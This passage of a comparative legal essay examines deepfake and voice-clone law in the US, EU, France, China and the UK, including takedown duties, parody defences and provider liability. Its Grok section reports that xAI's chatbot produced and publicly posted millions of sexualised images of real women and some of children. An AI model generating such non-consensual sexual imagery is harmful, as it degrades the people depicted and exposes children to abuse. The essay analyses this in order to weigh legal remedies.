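The United States has relied on a criminal offence and a duty on platforms to remove images. President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, describe its offence as "knowingly publishing" intimate images without consent, whether authentic or synthetic. For a synthetic image of an adult, which the Act calls a digital forgery, prosecutors must also prove the following:

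- The person shown did not consent to the publication.
- She had not voluntarily exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting.
- The image does not show a matter of public concern.
- The publisher intended to cause harm, or the publication did cause harm, which can be psychological, financial or reputational.

The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish such an image is also an offence.

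Congress thus made psychological harm sufficient, whether or not the victim is famous or the image is sold. But an image counts as a digital forgery only if a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, could not distinguish it from an authentic one, so Sun's cartoons would fall outside the Act. The porter could argue that his label takes his picture outside it too, since anyone viewing the whole picture sees the words "AI-generated". Prosecutors would answer that a label does not make the body look any less real. The Act does not settle the point. It also covers only publication, so someone who makes a sexual deepfake and shows it to nobody does not commit the offence.

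The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026, a year after the Act became law. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the duty applies broadly to websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for content from users. Once a platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the image and its duplicates. The victim has to sign the request, help the platform find the image, state in good faith that she did not consent to its publication, and give her contact details. She does not have to prove a crime or hire a lawyer. But the duty to look for copies covers only identical ones the platform knows of, so a cropped version may require a new request.

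The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, enforces the duty. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to a range of platforms before the May 19 compliance deadline, according to the law firm Wiley's *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026). Just after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites. The agency has also opened a website for complaints and can seek $53,088 for each violation (FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026). In late September it was still asking victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline (FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). It does not appear to have announced a case against a platform by early December.

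### False complaints

Critics mainly object that people can abuse the removal duty. A politician could claim that an embarrassing but lawful photograph is an intimate image, or a rival could try to have an adult performer's own videos removed. American copyright law has a similar notice system, but uploaders can contest a removal, and anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes can be liable for damages. The TAKE IT DOWN Act has neither safeguard. It also protects platforms from liability if they remove lawful material in good faith.

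These rules give platforms a strong reason to comply with every request. Reed Smith's *Covered platforms are you ready to take it down* explains that one complaint can establish a violation if it shows that somebody made a valid request and the image is still online. A platform risks a penalty of $53,088 for wrongly refusing a request, but normally risks nothing under the Act for wrongly granting one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned of this incentive in 2025, as did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of such images and supported the criminal offence. Trump had told Congress that he would also use the bill for himself.

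The objection is right about the incentives, though nobody seems to have measured how many requests are false. But a deepfake can do most of its harm in two days, so the objection does not justify a longer deadline. Congress could keep the deadline but penalize knowingly false requests and create a way to have lawful material restored, which would not delay the removal of real victims' images.

### The DEFIANCE bill

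The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not let the nurse sue the porter. Since 2022 a federal law has allowed people to sue over real intimate images, and the DEFIANCE bill would extend that right to sexual deepfakes. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* sets out the bill's terms. A victim could sue anyone who knowingly made a deepfake, shared it, requested and received it, or held it intending to share it. The defendant must have known that the victim did not consent, or recklessly ignored that possibility. Labelling the image as fake would be no defence, although the porter might be able to use that argument under the TAKE IT DOWN Act.

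Under the bill, a victim could claim fixed damages of $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She would not have to prove a financial loss, which she may not have suffered, or describe her distress in detail. She could also sue under a pseudonym, which matters because a lawsuit in her own name could lead more people to look for the picture. She would have ten years to sue from the time she discovers the deepfake, or from her eighteenth birthday if that is later.

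The Senate passed the bill on 13 January 2026, but the House of Representatives has not voted on it. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that on 17 November Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, urged the House to act. The bill, like the NO FAKES bill, will lapse if the present Congress ends without passing it.

### The European directive of 2024

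The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women and domestic violence requires member states to create criminal offences in national law by 14 June 2027. Under Article 5, they must punish anyone who makes or alters material so that a person appears to be engaged in sexually explicit activities, and then publishes it online without that person's consent, if this is likely to cause the person serious harm. States must also punish threats to publish such material in order to coerce someone, and provide for its prompt removal. The maximum sentence must be at least one year in prison.

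The directive may not cover the porter's picture. For real images, Article 5 refers to sexually explicit activities or a person's intimate parts, but for manipulated images it mentions only the activities. A deepfake that shows the nurse standing naked, but not doing anything sexual, may therefore fall outside it. Sharing the picture with three colleagues may also not count as making it accessible to "the public". Finally, the directive's preamble describes deepfakes as material that would falsely appear authentic, and it is doubtful that a picture labelled as a deepfake would.

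These are minimum rules, and France already goes further. The French law of May 2024 that extended the offence of publishing deceptive montages also created a separate offence for sexual ones, in Article 226-8-1 of the Criminal Code. Showing the content to one other person is enough. The penalty is up to two years in prison and a fine of €60,000, or three years and €75,000 if the offender published it online. Parliament left out the exception for content that is labelled or obviously artificial, evidently because it thought that a sexual montage can degrade someone even if it deceives nobody. A label could therefore protect the porter from prosecution in France for a clone of the nurse's singing voice, but not for this picture. The French offence does require a third person to see the content, so it would not cover the images that Sun sent only to Cheng.

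### Grok

These laws mostly deal with one offender and one image at a time, but a widely available tool can quickly produce more images than victims can report. This happened with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress or sexualise people in photographs, and its account posted the results publicly on X.

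The counts vary with the sample and the definition. The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January, according to Computer Weekly. Over half of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. The New York Times estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a random sample of 20,000 images to estimate a total of about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 of children.

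Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the last figure as at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This overstates the evidence, because the group extrapolated the number from about a hundred images in its sample and counted sexualised pictures of children, some of which may not meet the legal definition of abuse material. The group's total also includes adults in swimwear or underwear. Still, both large estimates exceed a million sexualised images, and no system of individual complaints could have dealt with that many in under two weeks.

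X at first blamed its users for their prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. On 9 January it limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers, so fewer people could make such images, but it did not forbid the images themselves. Within a week it announced measures to stop the account from creating intimate images of real people. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reports that X promised to stop Grok from "undressing" people in places where this is illegal, which makes a victim's protection under that promise depend on local law. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had still found explicit AI-generated content on Grok's platform.

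Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in January, but European regulators have taken longer. Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, began investigating X on 12 January, and the investigation was still open in mid-October (Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). By then Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties concerning illegal content, after X fixed a separate problem that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom can investigate X because users share content there, but it has warned that current law limits what it can do about standalone chatbots (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

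The European Commission is also investigating X under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". The Commission had not reached a decision by 3 December. Jess Asato, a British MP and one of the victims, asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*.

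### The EU ban on systems

The Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act contained no ban on tools for making sexual deepfakes. The Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament added a similar one (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Michael McNamara, an MEP who helped steer the bill through Parliament, described the purpose of such apps as "humiliating, degrading and objectifying" people (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

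The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026) lists three prohibitions in the agreement reached in May. Companies may not put an AI system on the EU market for the purpose of creating non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material. They also may not market any system without reasonable safety measures to prevent people from creating such material with it. Deployers, who use AI systems in their work or business, may not use a system to create it. The rule on safety measures could apply to a general image generator like Grok, even if its provider says it never intended such use. The AI Act exempts personal, non-professional use, so the porter is not a deployer, and the ban would affect the company that supplied his tool but not him.

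According to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026), the ban covers realistic pictures, videos and sound recordings that expose the intimate parts of an identifiable person, or show that person in a sexual act, without explicit consent. Sun's cartoons would again fall outside the ban. Many of the Grok images probably would too, since a picture of a woman in a bikini usually shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. The woman can still have a claim under her own country's personality rights, where a court can consider how the picture affects her dignity and not only how much skin it shows.

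Minnesota has also passed a ban, and xAI sued in July to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026) is critical of both Grok and such apps but considers the law far too broad.

The European ban has had little visible effect so far, though it is only days old. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten leading nudification websites were still accessible on the afternoon the ban took effect. The tenth, which was governed by Estonian law, seemed to have gone offline. Together the ten sites drew over 38 million visits in October, more than six million of them from the EU.

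Vergnolle wonders whether Europe needed a new rule or should have enforced the Digital Services Act more vigorously. For X, enforcement might have been enough. But that Act requires only very large services to assess risks, while the ban also covers small websites that do nothing except produce such images. Their operators may have no office or assets in the EU, which makes fines hard to collect. The Commission has therefore also formally asked companies it can reach, namely Apple, Google and Meta, how they prevent the spread of these tools.

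## Where does free expression limit these rights?

People who make sexual deepfakes can rarely claim to be commenting on anything, so free expression seldom helps them. It is a much stronger defence for people who clone politicians. Suppose a comedian uses a transport minister's public speeches to clone his voice, then plays it over film of an empty railway station. The cloned voice sings an invented confession that the minister closed the line because his brother-in-law owns the local bus company. The video has two versions, one labelled "AI parody" throughout and one unlabelled.

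Chinese law deals with a comedian's video that clones a minister's face or voice mainly through a list of permitted uses. European courts weigh the minister's interests against the comedian's in each case. American courts start from a constitutional right to speak, which most of the minister's possible claims would have to overcome.

### China: no exception for parody

Article 1020 of the Civil Code lets people use a portrait without consent, if they do so reasonably, for five purposes:

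- Personal study, art appreciation, classroom teaching or scientific research, using pictures that are already public and only as far as necessary.
- News reporting, where showing the person is unavoidable.
- The legal duties of state bodies, as far as necessary.
- Showing a particular public place, where including the person is unavoidable.
- Other acts that protect the public interest or the person's own lawful interests.

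The same list should apply to voices through Article 1023. The National People's Congress did not include parody, so the comedian would have to argue that mocking a minister protects the public interest. That argument might still fail, because Article 1020 removes the need for consent, but the ban on forgery in Article 1019 is in a separate sentence with no exceptions. A strict judge could hold that a cloned voice breaks this ban whatever its purpose.

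Article 999 gives the comedian a better argument. It allows reasonable use of a person's name, portrait, personal information "and the like" in the public interest, for news reporting or "supervision of public opinions" (舆论监督), the Chinese term for public scrutiny of officials and institutions. The user is liable only if the use harms the person unreasonably. A song about a minister's conflict of interest is arguably such scrutiny, but the article suits people who report real conduct better than people who invent it. Article 1025, the matching rule on reputation, withdraws protection from anyone who fabricates facts or uses insulting words.

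With the label, the comedian can argue that the song is a joke nobody believes, so it asserts no facts. He could still lose if the court finds it insulting, even if he calls it art, because Article 1027 allows claims over insulting or defamatory artistic works about real people. Without the label, he would probably lose if viewers believed the confession. The 2026 Opinion's rule on synthetic voices that make false statements covers almost exactly this situation. Humour alone does not seem to be a defence either. Cao reports that some defendants told the Beijing Internet Court they had swapped faces just for fun, and that Judge Zhao Qi replied that the Code forbids broadcasting someone's features without permission.

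A Chinese minister would hardly need to sue, however, because regulators can have platforms remove political content. Rules on synthetic media in force since 2023 also forbid using it to damage the country's image. Defamation can be a crime too. The victim normally has to bring the case, but the state can prosecute if it considers that the statement seriously harmed public order or national interests. China's constitution guarantees free speech and the right to criticise officials, but courts cannot strike down a statute for violating it.

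These controls make the Code's text a poor guide to what a Chinese comedian can safely publish. They can apply even to material that shows no one's likeness. In 2017 Chinese social media services blocked pictures of Winnie-the-Pooh, whom users had compared with Xi Jinping. Adding a parody exception to Article 1020 would help people who mock actors and companies, but probably not people who mock ministers.

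### Europe: weighing private life against expression

The European Convention on Human Rights protects private life in Article 8 and freedom of expression in Article 10. The European Court of Human Rights gives both rights equal respect, so in principle the result should be the same whether the person portrayed or the publisher complains. The court developed its test in cases about magazine photographs of Caroline von Hannover, the princess of Monaco. German courts had refused to stop the publication of many pictures of her daily life because they regarded her as a "figure of contemporary society *par excellence*". According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's summary, the European court found in 2004 that this classification could not justify the intrusion, since she had a "legitimate expectation" that the law would protect her private life.

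She lost a second case in 2012. By then the German courts had barred some pictures of her skiing holiday but allowed one, because it illustrated an article about how the family was coping with the illness of her father, Prince Rainier. The European court accepted this distinction and set out five factors, which would apply to the minister's song roughly as follows:

| Factor | The minister's song |
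|---|---|
| Contribution to a debate of general interest | Strong, since it concerns a railway closure and a possible conflict of interest |
| How well known the person is, and the subject | He is a politician, and the song is mainly about his official decisions |
| The person's earlier conduct | He has sought publicity for his transport policy, which counts slightly against him |
| Content, form and consequences | Depends on whether viewers take the song for satire or for a recording |
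| How the picture was obtained | The comedian used public speeches and did not intrude on him |

On the same day, the court decided a case about a German newspaper's reports of an actor's arrest. In that case, the court also considered whether the information was true and how severe the sanction was, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Truth matters more for clones than for the holiday photographs, because the photographs were genuine.

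A 2007 judgment is closer to the minister's case. An Austrian artist had painted public figures in sexual poses, using faces cut from newspaper photographs. One of them, a politician, obtained an order against exhibiting the work. The European court held, by four votes to three, that the order violated freedom of expression. It reasoned that the painting plainly did not suggest that the scenes were real and that satire works by exaggeration and distortion. The same reasoning should protect the labelled song.

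The outcome for the unlabelled song is less certain. The singing suggests that the video is fake, because ministers do not normally sing their confessions. If viewers believed it anyway, a German court could apply the ruling on Ron Sommer's stretched face, under which satire does not automatically excuse an undisclosed manipulation. The court could order the comedian to add a label, a milder sanction than banning the video. The Danish draft would probably give a similar result, since its parody exception does not cover seriously harmful misinformation.

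The Berlin judgment on Bruce Willis's dubbing actor would not help the minister much, because the videos in that case did not comment on the dubbing actor, whereas the song is about the minister.

### The United States: a cannonball and three comedians

The US Supreme Court has decided only one case directly on the right of publicity, *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard Broadcasting* (1977). Hugo Zacchini's human cannonball act lasted about 15 seconds. A television station filmed all of it at an Ohio fair against his wishes and showed it on the news. By five votes to four, the court held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not shield the station from having to pay him. People who can see the entire act on television have less reason to buy a ticket. But the station could have reported on the act freely, and the comedian has not broadcast any performance that the minister sells,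 so the ruling gives the minister little support.

*Zacchini* gave little guidance on works that reinterpret a person. In *Comedy III Productions, Inc. v. Gary Saderup, Inc.* (2001), the California Supreme Court borrowed a test from copyright law. Saderup had drawn the Three Stooges, a comedy trio who had died, and sold the drawing on lithographs and T-shirts. The court asked whether he had added enough creative elements to transform the likeness into more than an imitation. It found that he had not, because he had put his skill into an accurate portrait. An artist can also succeed by showing that the work's value does not come mainly from the celebrity's fame, according to a passage quoted in Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2003). In the same court's *Winter v. DC Comics*, comic-book villains based on two musicians passed the test because the artists had turned them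 into half-human, half-worm creatures.

Peles's paper *Comedy III Productions v. Saderup* explains that the court had to look to copyright because the right of publicity has no built-in protection for speech, whereas copyright allows fair use and leaves ideas free. But the test the court borrowed suits clones badly, because it rewards changes to the likeness and people who clone a voice usually want to change it as little as possible. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a video game that realistically showed a college quarterback playing football. The comedian could answer that nobody knows the minister as a singer, and that the words, the tune and the joke are new. He should succeed, because the *Comedy III* court expressly counted lampooning and social criticism as possible forms of transformation.

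He might not need the test, because California's publicity statute for living people exempts uses in news, public affairs and political campaigns. The version for deceased people that applied in *Comedy III* exempted works of "political or newsworthy value", according to the opinion on FindLaw.

The Supreme Court also considered an invented confession in *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988). A mock advertisement had the preacher Jerry Falwell describe a drunken sexual encounter with his mother, and small print called it a parody. The court held unanimously that a public figure cannot recover damages for emotional distress over such a piece unless it contains a false statement of fact, made knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth. The jury had found that nobody could reasonably take the advertisement for fact, and the same is true of the labelled song. Without the label, the minister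 could sue for defamation if reasonable viewers would believe the confession. He could easily prove that the comedian knew it was false, though the comedian might reply that he never expected anyone to take it seriously.

### Laws against election deepfakes

Several states have tried to stop deceptive fakes of candidates. In July 2024 the commentator Christopher Kohls posted a mock campaign video, labelled as parody, in which a clone of Kamala Harris's voice called her the "ultimate diversity hire". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the video that September when he signed AB 2839, a law against deceptive campaign fakes. Legislators had introduced the bill in February, before the video existed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024).

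Kohls and other satirists sued. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California held AB 2839 unconstitutional. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections, but found it had not used the least restrictive means. The law penalised fakes likely to harm a candidate but not flattering ones. It let anyone who received the content sue, not only the person shown. Parodists had to add a notice that would have filled the screen in many videos, and Judge Mendez wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke". He suggested California could instead target false information about when and where to vote, or let only candidates who had suffered harm sue.

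A companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove such fakes. Judge Mendez struck it down too, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. California appealed, and the satirists and platforms filed their answer in March 2026, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page kept by Kohls's lawyers.

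The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii ruled against Hawaii's law on 30 January 2026. The law applied from February of each election year and set criminal penalties for recklessly distributing deceptive media about candidates. One plaintiff wanted to post an AI image of Governor Josh Green holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels". The court's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) followed much of Judge Mendez's reasoning. Unlike California's law, Hawaii's covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as those that harmed one, but the judge doubted that this would matter in practice because candidates wouldn't sue over fakes that won them votes.

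Minnesota's law, which is still in force, makes it a crime to share a deepfake shortly before an election without the depicted person's consent and with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. The fake must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces much of a ruling by the region's federal appeals court. The court held that Kohls could not challenge the law, because his labelled parodies fell outside it, but that Mary Franson, a state legislator, could, because she had shared the Harris video without a label. She was refused a preliminary order only because she had waited sixteen months to sue, and the court did not decide whether the law is constitutional. The platform X is also challenging the law. A judge rejected its argument under Section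 230 but has yet to rule on free speech, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*.

If the minister were a candidate in Minnesota, the comedian could therefore post the labelled song safely, but a supporter who cropped out the label and shared it might commit a crime. The California and Hawaii rulings do not bind other courts, and they concern election laws, not publicity rights. Judge Mendez listed privacy and defamation claims among the existing remedies that made AB 2839 unnecessary. A claim that only the cloned person could bring might survive a free-speech challenge, even though AB 2839 did not.

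### Does satire need a realistic clone?

Critics of broad replica rights fear that powerful people will use them to suppress criticism, and the Hawaii judge's point about helpful fakes supports that concern. If every clone needs consent, the minister can tolerate one that praises him and sue over one that mocks him. This selectivity alone is not a decisive objection, because people also use defamation law only against unflattering statements. But a defamation claimant has to show a damaging falsehood, while a broad replica right would let the minister object to a song that deceived nobody.

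An exception for satire may not solve this. The NO FAKES bill has one, but platforms would have to apply it before any court did, as with the Danish draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has warned that such exceptions do little for people who cannot afford to litigate. Even if a comedian wins in court two years after the election, it is too late for his satire to reach its audience.

Defenders of replica rights can reply that satire rarely needs a realistic clone. Comedians have long mocked politicians with impressions, puppets and cartoons, and this one could sing the confession himself. The reply is convincing for laws that cover only realistic imitations, such as the NO FAKES bill. It is much weaker where the test is whether the person is recognisable, because a good puppet is recognisable too. The comedian could give up the clone and still face a claim.

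Some jokes also depend on an accurate imitation. The satirists in Hawaii argued that parody draws its power from "proximity to the original". Much of the humour in the Harris video came from hearing her disparage herself in what seemed to be her own voice, and a poor impression would have been less funny. The European court lets journalists choose their own reporting techniques, and judges have at least as much reason to give comedians the same freedom.

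But a comedian who needs a convincing voice does not need anyone to believe the recording is real. A small label evidently does not have to ruin a joke, even if one that fills the screen would. Kohls labelled his video, and users reposted it more than 240,000 times, although part of that is probably due to Elon Musk, who shared it without mentioning that it was a parody.

The law could therefore permit a realistic clone that mocks the person cloned, provided a reasonable viewer would not mistake it for a genuine recording. A label would be good evidence of this but would not be required. The minister would have no claim over the labelled song, and his claim over the unlabelled one would depend on whether the singing made it clear that the song was a joke. If someone removed the music and posted the confession as a leaked phone call, the minister should win.

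## Who is liable: the user, the platform or the developer?

The stranger who cloned the audiobook narrator's voice may be anonymous or have no money, so she will want to know whether she can also sue the companies whose services he used. Four parties may be involved. The user supplied the sample of her voice and the text. The host stores the audiobook on its website and lets people listen to it. The provider runs the cloning service, and the developer trained the model behind it. The AI system itself cannot be sued. As Zhao notes, the 2026 Opinion places responsibility on the people and companies that develop, provide or use it.

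One company can have several of these roles. Lovo and Suno each built a model and sold access to it, whereas the streaming company in the actress Dilraba's case only distributed a finished drama. The roles matter because they give different degrees of control. The legal scholar Xu Wei (2026) points out in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that a developer chooses its training data but cannot fully control what the model generates. Chinese scholars disagree about when that output should make a company liable. Some favour ordinary fault, some favour presumed fault or no-fault liability, and others would apply different rules to different uses.

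### The AI companion case

A Shanghai company ran a bookkeeping app in which users could create an "AI companion", give it a name and a profile picture, and make it their boyfriend, sister or mother. Many chose a public figure whom the court calls He X. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, the company's algorithms sorted the companions by identity and recommended "He X" to other users. Users could also "train" the character by uploading phrases, photographs and animated pictures that suited him. Some users helped review this material, and the company could use AI to sort it into a stock of replies, so that people felt they were talking to the real man.

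When He X sued, the company argued that users had made all the choices and uploaded all the pictures. Its user agreement forbade infringement, and it had deleted the companion after he complained. Under a simple notice-and-removal rule, which makes a service liable only if it fails to act after being told of infringing content, the company might have avoided liability. The court nevertheless held it liable as a provider of content, for infringing his rights in his name and portrait and his general personality right. It ordered the company to apologize and pay 203,000 yuan in compensation. The company appealed, then withdrew the appeal.

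The court reasoned that a company is no longer a neutral technical service once it builds its own purposes into its product's rules and algorithms. *SPC Releases Typical Cases on Protection of Personality Rights* (Yu, 2022) summarises the ruling as finding that the design "encouraged and organized" the uploads. The judges added that a software company is better placed than an ordinary user to obtain a celebrity's permission.

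The first reason, taken literally, is too broad, because every recommendation system serves some purpose of the company that built it. The facts support a narrower reading. The company pooled what users had uploaded about one man, built a character from it and offered that character to people who had not asked for him. A cloning service that published a list of its users' most popular celebrity voices would be doing much the same, but a service that turned a user's sample into a private file would not.

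### Article 7 of the 2026 Opinion

Sun Haoliang, vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains in *规则转译* (2026) that AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, come under product liability. Generative AI mainly produces digital information, and under Article 7 courts should be cautious about holding its providers liable. Article 7 covers two situations.

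In the first situation, the system generates infringing content that nobody asked for. A chatbot might falsely state that the narrator was convicted of fraud, or a video generator might give a character Xiao Zhan's face. The provider is liable if the victim notifies it and it does not promptly take necessary measures, such as stopping the system from generating the content.

In the second, a user maliciously induces the content through infringing prompts or similar means, which should include uploading a stolen voice sample. The user is liable, and the provider is also liable if it receives a notice and does not promptly stop the content or block the instructions that produce it.

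The Supreme People's Court's text requires a notice to contain the victim's real identity and preliminary evidence of the infringement. As evidence, the narrator could send one of her own recordings with the clone. Article 7 does not define "promptly", whereas the American TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours.

Zhou Jiahai, the head of the court's Research Office, defended the rule at the press conference. He said that providers produce too much content to check each item in advance and cannot predict what all their users will type, but can act once somebody reports a problem. The argument is persuasive when a chatbot makes something up, but weaker for voice cloning, where the provider knows that each upload is somebody's voice and could ask whose it is.

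For induced content, Article 7 refers to Article 1195 of the Civil Code, under which a provider that reacts too late shares liability with the user only for the additional harm. If the stranger clones one audiobook before the narrator complains and three more afterwards, the provider is liable for the last three at most. For content the system generates by itself, Article 7 covers "the damage caused" without this limit. A court could include harm from before the notice, although a provider with no reason for suspicion was hardly at fault at that point.

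The article does not mention users who infringe without malice, such as a pupil who clones a teacher's voice for a birthday poem. A court could fill that gap with Article 1195, which does not require malice.

### What a notice triggers

A website can comply with a notice by deleting a file, but a generative AI provider has to prevent infringing outputs that do not exist yet. Before the Opinion, Xu argued in *On the Application of Notification Rule in the Scenario of Generative AI Infringement* (2024) that a notified provider must keep the harmful content from reappearing, but only for a limited time and only as far as its business model and the state of the technology allow. Victims could identify the content with screenshots or conversation records.

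Xu also maintained that the notice rule is a ground for holding a company liable, not an exemption from liability. The Opinion's drafters instead compared it to the "safe harbour" that protects internet platforms. If the rule is a safe harbour, it should normally protect a provider that reacts promptly to every notice. On Xu's view, the narrator could still argue that the provider was at fault from the start because it offered a cloning tool without any checks. Article 3 supports Xu here, because its factors on prevention would matter little if only the response to a notice counted.

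The top court has left room for liability without notice. People's Court Daily reports that the court's adjudication committee did not rule out applying Article 1197 of the Code, which makes a service jointly liable if it knew or should have known that a user was infringing someone's rights and did nothing. Chinese lawyers call this the "red flag" rule. An uploaded file whose name identified Zhao Liying and suggested that she had not consented would be such a flag.

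In a copyright case, the Guangzhou Internet Court likewise held an AI image service liable because it had not taken reasonable care to avoid infringement, according to 新民周刊 (2025). The court ordered the service to adopt technical measures to prevent further infringing pictures and to pay 10,000 yuan. In *Yin*, by contrast, the cloud company that only hosted the synthetic voice paid nothing.

Fang Jianzhong, a professor at Hangzhou Dianzi University, argues in *用司法为人工智能系牢“安全带”* (2026) that the Opinion leaves the standard of fault too vague to apply easily. He has a point, because Article 3 lists the factors judges should consider without ranking them, so a provider cannot tell from the text how many checks are enough.

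### Who must explain where the voice came from?

The Opinion sets a stricter rule on evidence for copyright claims. The copyright owner must first show that the AI system generated the disputed content and that the content is substantially similar to the protected work. A developer that denies infringement must then produce evidence about its training data, its training process and how the model works, and explain the science if necessary. Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division, justified the rule by saying that AI is complex and opaque and that others cannot obtain the evidence (reported by Liu). Xiao Youdan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, considers the rule the most groundbreaking part of the copyright provisions (*最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*, Yicai, 2026).

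Li's reason applies equally to voices. The Chengdu actor could not inspect the data behind "Meng Shuai", just as a novelist cannot inspect a language model. However, the rule appears in the Opinion's part on intellectual property, and the articles on personality rights contain nothing like it. A defendant will argue that the court left it out deliberately. Similarity between voices is also weaker evidence of copying than similarity between long passages of text.

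Courts can reach much the same result without extending the copyright rule, because the Opinion has a general provision on withheld evidence. If a party controls documents or electronic data and refuses without good reason to produce them, the court may accept the other side's claim that the evidence would have harmed the case of the party withholding it, as The Beijing News explains in *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026). Article 17 also requires judges to guide the parties in producing evidence on the disputed facts. In Wang's case, the Shanghai courts had already expected the company to explain its voice once she had shown access and similarity. A judge in a voice case would therefore have a sound basis for demanding training records, provided the claimant had evidence beyond a resemblance.

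The audiobook narrator, though, needs the provider's log of uploads, which would show who supplied the sample and when. Training records would not help her much, because the stranger used a finished model. If courts adapt the copyright rule for voices, they should extend it to upload logs.

### Tennessee's rule for toolmakers

Tennessee's ELVIS Act makes a company liable for distributing or otherwise making available software, an algorithm or another tool whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce an individual's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. This liability can apply to both developers and providers, and the victim does not have to send a notice first.

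The clause clearly covers a website that sells ready-made models of famous singers without their permission. A general cloning tool is harder to classify because of the words "or function". The narrator could argue that the tool's only function is to produce people's voices, with or without their permission. But that reading would cover every cloning tool, including one that people use only for their own voices, and the words "without authorisation" would add nothing. A court is more likely to ask what people mainly use the tool for and how the company advertises it. A slogan such as "Sound like any star" would make it hard for the company to claim an innocent purpose.

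The NO FAKES bill has a similar clause for products primarily designed to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people. This wording would more clearly exclude most general-purpose tools.

### Does Section 230 cover generated output?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 forbids courts to treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The website that hosts the stranger's audiobook would rely on this rule. Unlike the Chinese and European rules, Section 230 normally protects even a host that ignores a notice.

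Section 230 does not protect platforms from intellectual property claims, and American courts disagree about whether right of publicity claims count. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit held that this exception covers only federal intellectual property law, so hosts in California can use Section 230 against state publicity claims. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states, disagreed in 2021 in the newscaster Karen Hepp's suit against Facebook over a dating advertisement that used her photograph. Tennessee is in neither circuit, but its ELVIS Act calls the right in one's voice a property right, which would help a claimant there argue that the exception applies.

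Whether Section 230 protects an AI provider depends on who creates the output. The section does not protect a company from liability for information that it helped to create or develop, even "in part". At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI that writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting other people's content and is therefore not protected. The two legislators who wrote the section, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it does not cover generative AI. Those who disagree compare a model to a neutral tool, because it responds to a user's request and draws on material that other people wrote. They add that without protection, companies might block anything remotely risky.

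The provider of a voice clone has a better argument than the provider of a chatbot that makes up a conviction, because the stranger chose the narrator's voice and every word it reads, while no user supplied the chatbot's lie. But the model generated the sound of her reading this novel, and that sound is what infringes her right. The Ninth Circuit held in 2008 that a website loses its protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. Under that test, the provider should lose. A provider in Lovo's position, accused of choosing and naming the stock voices itself, cannot blame a user.

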